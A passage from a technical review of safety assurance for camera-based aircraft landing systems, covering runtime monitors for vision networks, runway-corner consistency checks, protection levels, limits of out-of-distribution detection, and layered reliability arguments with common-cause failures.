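- An *ODD monitor* compares the current conditions with the declared ones. It usually applies simple rules to data from other sensors, such as satellite navigation for position and inertial sensors for attitude.
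- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the image resembles the training images, without using the model.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs in the model's output or internal values that the model is wrong.

A developer can program an ODD monitor to reject poses in any cell that has no test images, so that an untested pose leads to a go-around. But of the inputs in x = g(p, e), the monitor checks only p and whatever part of e the developer has declared. The afternoon shadow that misled the taxiing network appeared at a permitted time of day and in permitted sky conditions, so an ODD monitor would not have rejected the image. The monitor also depends on its sensors. If an aircraft is using the camera because satellite navigation has failed, the monitor can't use satellite navigation to check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone.

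An out-of-distribution monitor might flag the shadow if no training image contained one. It may accept a familiar-looking image on which the model errs, such as one of a distant runway whose worn paint affects only a few dozen pixels. An out-of-model-scope monitor could catch that error if it is detectable in the model's output or internal values.

### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor of each kind and tested them on LARD. They discarded the training images whose poses were outside the approach cone, which left about 64% of the set. They then trained a small standard object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways.

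The ODD monitor checks the six pose parameters against the cone but doesn't check the weather, which LARD's data do not record. The out-of-distribution monitor computes four properties of the whole image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor records the values in the detector's last layer for correct training detections, draws boxes around groups of them, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

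The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The team counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
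|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three in series | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the missed errors by almost half, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut the missed errors from 20% to about 12% of all images. The detector is wrong on 18% of the images that pass all three monitors, only slightly less than the 20% without monitors. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor does clearly better than random rejection.

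This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject a pose outside the cone even if the detector finds the runway. The LARD 2.0 team found that detectors often do find runways outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories. They conclude that the system would still be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, they degraded the same images with brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with strong brightness or with medium or strong noise, which removed all the errors but also every correct detection. With medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images. The monitor rejected 19% of the images with this blur, but the detector was wrong on only 31% of the rejected ones, so rejecting images at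 random would have worked better.

The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst in strong noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of images. It rejected 46% of the images that the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong, possibly because it checks the detector's boxes, and there may be no box to check if noise hides the runway completely.

### Checking whether four corners fit one runway

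Another approach uses the known shape of the runway. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate the four runway corners in a 224-by-224-pixel crop. For each corner, the networks output a horizontal and a vertical position, each with a standard deviation. The training loss penalises large errors and standard deviations that don't match the errors.

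A second program then searches for the aircraft pose that best explains the corners. It minimises the sum of

((predicted coordinate − coordinate implied by the pose) / standard deviation)²

over all eight coordinates, so uncertain corners count for less. To turn pixel uncertainty into position uncertainty, the program needs to know how far each corner moves in the image when the pose changes slightly. If a matrix H contains these rates and Σ contains the squared standard deviations of the coordinates, the covariance of the pose is approximately

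(Hᵀ Σ⁻¹ H)⁻¹.

A small pixel error can cause a large distance error when the runway is far away. If we estimated distance only from the runway's width in the image, f·W/Z pixels, a one-pixel error would change the estimate by about Z²/(f·W). With the LARD 2.0 camera described earlier and a 45-metre runway, that is about 900 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres, but only about 2 metres at 280 metres. The full calculation also uses the runway's length.

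The consistency check adapts *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Eight coordinates determine six pose numbers, which leaves two spare coordinates. If the network's errors follow its stated standard deviations, the minimised sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms on 1% of images.

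The mean errors for three different networks were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, the sum would be about 1.44 times as large as it should be on average, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 9.2 would rise from 1% to about 4%.

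Errors at an unfamiliar airport may be higher than these. The team split LARD's images at random, so pictures of the same runway probably appear in both the training and the validation set. Dario and colleagues split by runway because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks information between the sets.

To test the alarm, the team simulated a network that places the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The sums for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones. But the check can't detect errors that fit some pose. If all four corners shift by the same amount, a slightly different camera angle fits them. If the network finds the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they fit a pose perfectly, and the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the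 runways.

### Bounding the error after the check has passed

An image can pass the consistency check and still contain a fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore calculate a *protection level*, a limit that the error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. For each of the six pose numbers, it is

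(worst slope × largest fault likely to escape the check) + (multiplier × standard deviation).

The slope is the pose error a fault causes divided by the inconsistency it creates among the corners, calculated for the most harmful direction. The second term allows for ordinary noise. If the protection level exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable.

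A limit is possible only if the fault-free corners determine the pose. With s faulty corners out of four, this requires 2(4 − s) ≥ 6, so s can be at most 1. In the 2025 test, both far corners were wrong. The check caught that large shift, but the protection level does not cover two faulty corners. If other sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, only three pose numbers remain unknown, and the method can cover two faulty corners. Adding more runway markings would also help.

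The calculation also depends on how often corners are faulty. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues note that nobody has comparable figures for neural networks. They assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, two particular corners fail together in one image per million, and at least one of the six possible pairs fails in about six images per million. But a crossing runway could easily mislead the network about both far corners. If a tenth of all faults affected a pair, pairs would fail in about 400 images per million.

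### Monitoring the network's internal features

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that EASA, in its guidance, asks for monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They studied the last of these in a network that finds runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. They split the network's internal activity into 512 features and called a feature "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in images from four rendering programs. They called the rest, which depended more on the program, "stylistic".

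About 82% of the weight in the network's output layer was on contentful features, such as runway edges. The team then built a monitor that accepts an image if enough of 34 selected features are present. Its AUROC was 0.96, meaning it scores a random image with a runway above a random image without one 96% of the time.

However, the images without a runway were crops that contained none of its corners. It is much harder to judge whether the network has misplaced the corners of a visible runway. The weight on contentful features also may not indicate accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch, placed 80% of its weight on them, but its mean test error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. The team warns that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

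### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it recognises unfamiliar images, because a model can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. As the team brightened small photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.

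One study tested what a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would achieve by using the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. In most tests with new kinds of object, this monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed more errors when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or attacked, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

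The share of errors that a monitor misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of the images are unfamiliar, a monitor that flags exactly the unfamiliar images misses about 6% of the errors. If only 1 in 100 is unfamiliar, it misses about 86%, because most of the errors occur on familiar images. An airliner that flies mostly routine approaches is closer to the second case.

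Real monitors can be poor at recognising unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined methods that use a trained classifier's features or confidence. Feature-based methods measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. One network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats. A feature-based method that used this network to recognise dogs as unfamiliar had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Similarly, a runway detector may give a runway and a straight canal similar features if its training never required it to distinguish them.

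Confidence-based methods measure how strongly the classifier's output favors one class over the others. An ordinary photograph can get a low confidence score because it shows two objects, and an unfamiliar image can get a high one. In a test of 14 networks, the threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies. Larger networks learn more features, but even the largest one they tested couldn't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Training on examples of unfamiliar images helps mainly when the unfamiliar images seen later resemble those examples, and in one experiment it reduced accuracy on images in a changed style by more than 10%. That would be a poor trade-off for a landing system, which should work in slight haze rather than reject the image. Their experiments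 used everyday images and mostly concerned new kinds of object, so the figures don't apply directly to runways in new conditions.

### What a monitor can learn from familiar images alone

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether better methods could, in principle, solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if a method trained only on familiar data approaches the best achievable error rate as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They proved that detection is not learnable in this sense if the two kinds of data can overlap, so that the same image could be of either kind.

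Suppose, for example, that very hazy images make up 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that a monitor can classify all other images correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. Let α be the share of unfamiliar images in operation. A monitor that accepts very hazy images has an error rate of 0.5α, and one that rejects them has an error rate of 0.1(1 − α). Accepting them is better if α is below one sixth, and rejecting them is better if α is above it. Training images that are all familiar provide no information about α or about how many unfamiliar images are very hazy, so adding more of them can't show which monitor is better.

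Fang and colleagues showed that even without overlap, standard networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but with a single familiar class, their theorem also requires a monitor that can represent nearly every way of dividing the possible inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. For full-HD images, this would take about 10^14,981,179 bits of memory.

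*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends an earlier paper's results to monitors that only have to rank images by how familiar they are. Under both papers' results, detection can still be learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. The results rule out a method that works everywhere, but they don't rule out one that works for a particular application.

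Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give more favourable conditions. Detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar images are always more than some fixed distance apart, or if their distributions don't overlap and one of them has a smooth density. In the first case, a monitor can accept any image within that distance of a training image and reject the rest. Pixel distance is a poor choice for this, as the earlier example of the erased runway showed. The monitor also rejects familiar images unless the training set has an example near each of them, so it needs the dense coverage of images that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

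### The monitor has the same images to cover

A learned monitor processes the same millions of pixel values as the vision model, so its developer also has to show that it works on untested images, especially those on which the vision model fails. A second monitor that checks the first would need the same evidence.

One reply is that some monitors have a much simpler task. An ODD monitor compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. The geometric check receives eight coordinates and eight standard deviations, whatever the image shows, so engineers can work out mathematically which errors it will miss, as Bruvik and colleagues do.

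But the network produces the standard deviations, so part of the objection remains. Valentin and colleagues warned in 2025 that the network may make large errors on out-of-distribution images while predicting low uncertainty. If the standard deviations are too large, the consistency check will pass almost anything, but the protection level will grow in proportion and make the system unavailable. If they are small and the four predicted corners are wrong but fit another pose, neither calculation will raise an alarm.

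A monitor can also compare estimates from successive frames. An airliner at 140 knots moves about 2.4 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, so an estimate that jumps by 184 metres from one frame to the next must be wrong. Dario and colleagues include such checks among out-of-model-scope monitors but did not test one. A check like this would miss a slow drift or an error present from the first frame, such as when the network follows a parallel runway throughout the approach.

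A developer can estimate what fraction of the vision model's errors a monitor catches by testing it on a random sample of those errors. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of them, the developer needs to see it catch all 29 errors in a sample of 29. If the model errs on 1 approach in 1,000, collecting 29 errors takes about 29,000 approaches. Artificial faults are much easier to produce, but they test the monitor only on faults that someone thought of.

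### Needless go-arounds

Even a monitor that catches most errors can cause many needless go-arounds if errors are rare. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises false alarms on 1% of approaches. In 100,000 approaches:

- The model errs on 100.
- The monitor catches 90 of these errors and misses 10, so the undetected error rate is 1 in 10,000.
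- The monitor also causes 1,000 needless go-arounds, or about 11 for each error it catches.

In general, if the model errs on a share q of approaches and the monitor catches a share c of the errors and raises false alarms on a share w of approaches, then

undetected error rate = q · (1 − c)

needless go-arounds per catch = w / (q · c).

The second formula has q in the denominator, so the ratio gets worse as the model improves. If the model errs on only 1 approach in 10,000, the same monitor reduces undetected errors to 1 approach in 100,000 but causes 111 needless go-arounds for each error it catches. More than 99% of its alarms are false, and crews may stop trusting them.

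Dario and colleagues' three monitors together caught 48% of the detector's errors and rejected 39% of the images it got right. If those rates stayed the same for a detector that errs on 1 image in 1,000, the monitors would reject about 800 correctly processed images for every error caught.

Those are rates per image, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per approach is much stricter. An approach has roughly 2,300 frames, so if false alarms were independent between frames, that rate would allow only about one in 230,000 images. The threshold in the four-corner check would have to rise from 9.2 to about 24.7, which would let through corner errors about 1.6 times as large. In practice, the threshold could be somewhat lower, because neighbouring frames are similar and a monitor can wait for several alarms in a row. But waiting uses up time the crew may need for the go-around.

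Valentin and colleagues (2026) cite aviation's target for airliners as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Not every error the monitor misses would be catastrophic, since a pilot who can see the runway may notice it. But if a model errs on 1 approach in 1,000, and the monitor alone had to reduce undetected errors to one in a billion approaches, it could miss at most one error in a million. The developer would have to measure that miss rate on the model's own errors, because the monitor may tend to fail on the same images as the model.

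## Layered assurance: combining tests, monitors and independent sensors

A monitor allowed to miss only one error in a million is about as hard to validate as the vision model it checks. Developers therefore rarely expect a single component to meet aviation's target for catastrophic failures. They combine the camera with monitors, other sensors and a crew, so that each layer has an easier target. They then need less evidence from parameter coverage, but they also have to show that the layers don't fail together.

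Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show one way to derive the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

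### Testing for a billion hours

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)), or about 10 billion hours (1.14 million years). Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

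Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the assessor started with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. A stronger starting belief in the system's reliability raises the final confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the belief. An assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

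Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

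A vision developer could test three billion approaches in simulation. At 2,300 frames per approach, that is about 7 trillion images, which 1,000 processors could handle in about 80 days if each processed 1,000 images a second. But the result would apply only to the simulator. To extend it to real approaches using the total variation distance described earlier, the developer would have to show that the simulated and real distributions differ by less than about one part in a billion.

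Ordinary aviation software doesn't have to pass such a test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults. Regulators instead expect developers of critical software to follow strict procedures for writing and checking it, and Littlewood and Rushby think experience supports this approach. Those procedures depend on tracing code back to requirements. Engineers often can't say which part of a neural network meets which requirement, so they have less reason to trust the procedures alone.

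### An easier target for the camera

The layered reply accepts that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ for a vision model. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000, the monitor misses one error in ten, and a second sensor that could expose the error fails on 1 approach in 100,000. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same approach is

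10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹.

This is a rate per approach. For a one-hour flight with one landing, it is also the rate per flight hour, and on longer flights the hourly rate is lower.

The developer can test the camera's share of this claim with about 3,000 independent approaches. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, which takes roughly 30,000 approaches. Coverage can support the camera's more modest share by helping the developer find gaps in the random sample and poses where the model is weak.

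The crew can provide another layer of protection, and restricting the camera's role can relax the required failure rate. If a pilot flies the approach by eye and the camera only gives advice, an error may not be catastrophic. Aviation's usual severity scale allows failures with "major" but not hazardous consequences at up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For one-hour flights, 300,000 independent approaches without a failure would demonstrate that rate directly. A hundred aircraft making four landings a day each could record that many in about two years, with the camera running but not controlling anything.

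Such restrictions fit the regulators' plans. Safety risk mitigation is one of four building blocks in EASA's approach to trustworthy AI, according to Werner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists an incremental approach among its principles in *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* (2024). But two years of advisory use on clear days would provide little evidence about automatic landings in haze. The developer would have to test again before lifting the restriction.

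### Approaches that are hard for both channels

The multiplication above assumes independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, and far more of them failed on the same inputs than independence would predict.

Separate teams can make the same mistake, but versions can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of approaches are hazy, and each of two vision systems fails on a tenth of the hazy approaches and never on the clear ones. Each system fails on 1 approach in 1,000, so multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million. In fact, both fail on

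0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of approaches, or 1 in 10,000, even if their failures are independent once we know that an approach is hazy. In general, the joint failure rate is the product of the two rates plus the covariance of the channels' failure rates across different inputs. A *channel* here is one of the systems that can prevent the accident.

This is also the best reason to use different kinds of sensor. If the second channel used radio signals and failed only on clear approaches, the two channels would never fail together. Littlewood and Rushby say that different designs can help considerably even when their failures are not independent. They cite the Airbus flight control systems, which had apparently had no critical failure where Airbus used diverse designs. But such records take years of service, and a developer needs a safety argument before the first passenger flight.

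Testing the channels together doesn't show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

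### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to avoid estimating the covariance. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly declare free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel can shut down the reactor.

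They call a channel *perfect* if it never has a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Perfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we know p_A and p_B, a failure of A on one demand therefore tells us nothing more about whether B is perfect.

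The system's failure probability is then at most p_A × p_B. The difficulty of individual demands no longer matters, because p_B measures doubt about whether B contains any critical fault, not how often B fails.

In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something defeats both channels, which gives a limit of approximately

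C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵ because of C. Assessors in Britain commonly refuse to accept a figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good its evidence looks.

A landing monitor must meet a demanding standard to count as B. The four-corner check, for example, accepts the corners of a parallel runway, so it is certainly imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, even if engineers prove its code correct. With P_B = 1, their formula gives no credit for the errors the monitor does catch.

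A better candidate is a simple program that compares the aircraft's satellite position and radio height with a safe corridor and orders a go-around if the aircraft leaves it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring such system-level safety properties instead of a component's detailed requirements, because faults often lie in the requirements themselves. The corridor check doesn't process images, so its developer doesn't face the coverage problem. But the claim of perfection applies to the channel's whole design, including how it uses its sensors, and the developer must account for equipment failures separately.

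### One cause that defeats every layer

Now suppose that 1% of the camera's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor and the second sensor. These *common-cause failures* happen on 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of approaches, so the combined failure rate can't be lower than that, however good the other layers are on the remaining approaches. This minimum is 10,000 times the rate calculated under independence.

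| Camera failures that defeat all three layers | Combined failure rate per approach |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁵ |

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 camera failures defeat the other layers, the developer would have to collect about 300 camera failures and find none that did. At 1 failure per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 300,000 approaches. Showing that the share is below 1 in a million takes three billion approaches, as many as testing the complete system. Layering makes each component easier to test without making the combined failure rate easier to demonstrate by testing.

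Engineers can also look for common causes directly, and several are plausible on an approach:

- Haze or glare can affect the camera and the pilot's view at the same time. A parallel runway could mislead both.
- A wrong runway position in a database could affect both a satellite-guided approach and a vision system that uses the same coordinates to work out where the aircraft is.
- A power or data fault could disable equipment that is separate in every other way.
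- Jammed satellite signals, as noted earlier, can remove the second sensor just when the crew relies on the camera.

Good engineering, such as separate power supplies and databases, can reduce these risks. But Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which an independent fuel warning system failed to help. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks still held fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. On that flight, the chosen computer had a fault that prevented it from sending commands.

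Another unit monitored fuel levels separately and could raise a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers normally had better data. A mistaken criterion for a "healthy" computer had therefore disabled both the control and the warning. A landing system could have the same weakness if its designers let a network's high-confidence output override a monitor to avoid needless go-arounds.

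Sensor processing can also be a shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data had no diverse backup. A vision system would have a similar problem if two different networks received images from the same faulty exposure control.

### Estimating the camera's failure rate cell by cell

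Even the modest claim of 10⁻³ needs an estimate that reflects real operations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a method based on cells in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues extended it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022). A *safety case* is a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough. Their method works as follows:

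1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in operation.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and estimate the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its expected use and add up the results, with a measure of uncertainty.
5. Compare the total with the failure rate that the safety case allows for this component.

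Unlike pose cells, these cells contain similar inputs, and the method doesn't require a cell to succeed or fail as a whole. Suppose there are three groups of cells:

| Share of operation | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |

The total is about 1.2 errors per 10,000 inputs, and 85% of it comes from the rarest group. A simple coverage figure would count all three groups as covered, whereas this calculation shows the developer which one matters most. However, the result is sensitive to the estimate of expected use. If the rarest group actually made up 3% of operation, the total would be more than two and a half times as high.

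Nobody can fill pixel space with such cells, so for images the method examines small regions around a sample of existing pictures. It compresses the pictures with an autoencoder and uses the compressed versions to estimate how common each kind is. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge two basic difficulties, the lack of correctly labelled data and poor scaling to large input spaces, and describe their solutions as preliminary compromises. The later paper applies the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle, not to aircraft.

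Altered copies of a runway image are no more independent than frames of one video. Testing a million altered copies of one image from each of 3,000 approaches can reveal errors on similar images that a single test per approach would miss, but the sample still covers only 3,000 approaches.

### The arguments in runway projects

EASA and the company Daedalean worked on layered arguments in two joint projects. The first used landing guidance as its example and considered how a safety assessment could combine statistical guarantees for a network with monitoring and with filtering over successive images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, on a camera system for spotting other aircraft, and states that the report creates no expectation of future approval.

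Filtering can make a network look much more reliable than it is. Suppose the network misses 1% of images, and the filter fails only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 10⁻¹⁰. But if each miss comes from a shadow that lasts several seconds, the probability is close to 1%.

Cima and colleagues also call it essential to check that inputs come from the distribution identified during development, since any guarantee for the network depends on it. A monitor that performs this check can reject dangerous images, and it also supports the claim about how often the network fails on the images it accepts. A faulty monitor would weaken both parts of the argument, so a safety case shouldn't count them as independent.

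The FAA also worked with Daedalean on a camera-based landing system for small aircraft, which they tested in flight and described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. A flight trial can show that a system works with real cameras and weather, but a few dozen approaches are too few to show that it rarely fails. Even 30 approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

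In June 2026, the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a three-year project. It assesses runtime assurance, methods for testing AI components, and contingency plans for when those components fail. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and concludes that assurance methods must improve significantly before aircraft can safely use AI components in critical roles.

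A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), sets out a layered design for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA published the report in July but does not treat it as policy. DAL A is the most demanding level of design assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management computer compares the three results before it sends steering commands.

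The safety argument must establish three properties. *Intent* means the requirements describe what the users want. *Correctness* means the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything in the system beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect. Since nobody can trace each part of a network to a requirement, Paul and colleagues argue for innocuity by listing the ways the network could contribute to an accident and requiring a safeguard against each.

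They accept that the network may give a wrong answer on an ordinary image it has never seen. The network cannot detect such an error, so they require the flight management computer to announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They also require the training data to include every *known* variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the output. This requirement does not cover unmodelled factors, so the comparison between cameras has to protect against them.

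However, the comparison helps only if the networks make different errors. If two networks agree on the same wrong answer, the rule as written doesn't trigger a failure announcement. This could happen if all three subsystems used the example network or a similar one, because they would all perform worst at night. The developers trained the example network on 179,327 simulated images from one runway, taken in four conditions. Its loss on test images was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 under overcast skies and 3.7 in the afternoon.

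Falling back is also harder than on an approach, because the aircraft is already on the runway. Paul and colleagues classify the loss of steering data from all three subsystems as catastrophic, as they do misleading data. Each subsystem has a filter that rejects unfamiliar images, so an unexpected condition that made all three reject their images would be dangerous. A monitor is therefore useful here only if the aircraft has another way to steer.

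Paul and colleagues leave several questions to future work, including how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for ordinary sensors, and how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex operating domain. Their argument shows where coverage evidence belongs in a layered design, but they provide no measured numbers for the multiplication.

### Weak evidence in every layer

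Critics worry that a long list of safeguards can make weak evidence look strong. Littlewood and Strigini complain that safety arguments often combine test results, good development practice and diverse designs in an "informal, non rigorous, and often unconvincing manner". When they considered how to combine such evidence properly, they found that a good development record and long failure-free testing together support more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

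Uncertainty about a single layer can dominate the result. Return to the camera with a failure rate of 10⁻³ and the monitor that misses one error in ten. Suppose we are 95% sure that the second sensor fails on only 1 approach in 100,000 when the other two have failed, but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected failure rate for the whole system is then about

0.05 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

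which is 50 times the target. A safety case that reported only the most likely figure for each layer would still show 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Rushby keep such doubts visible with a method they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the probability of channel B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on a demand is below 10⁻⁸. The 85% figure holds even if the two doubts are not independent. But there is still up to a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, and the calculation puts no limit on how high the failure rate would be in that case.

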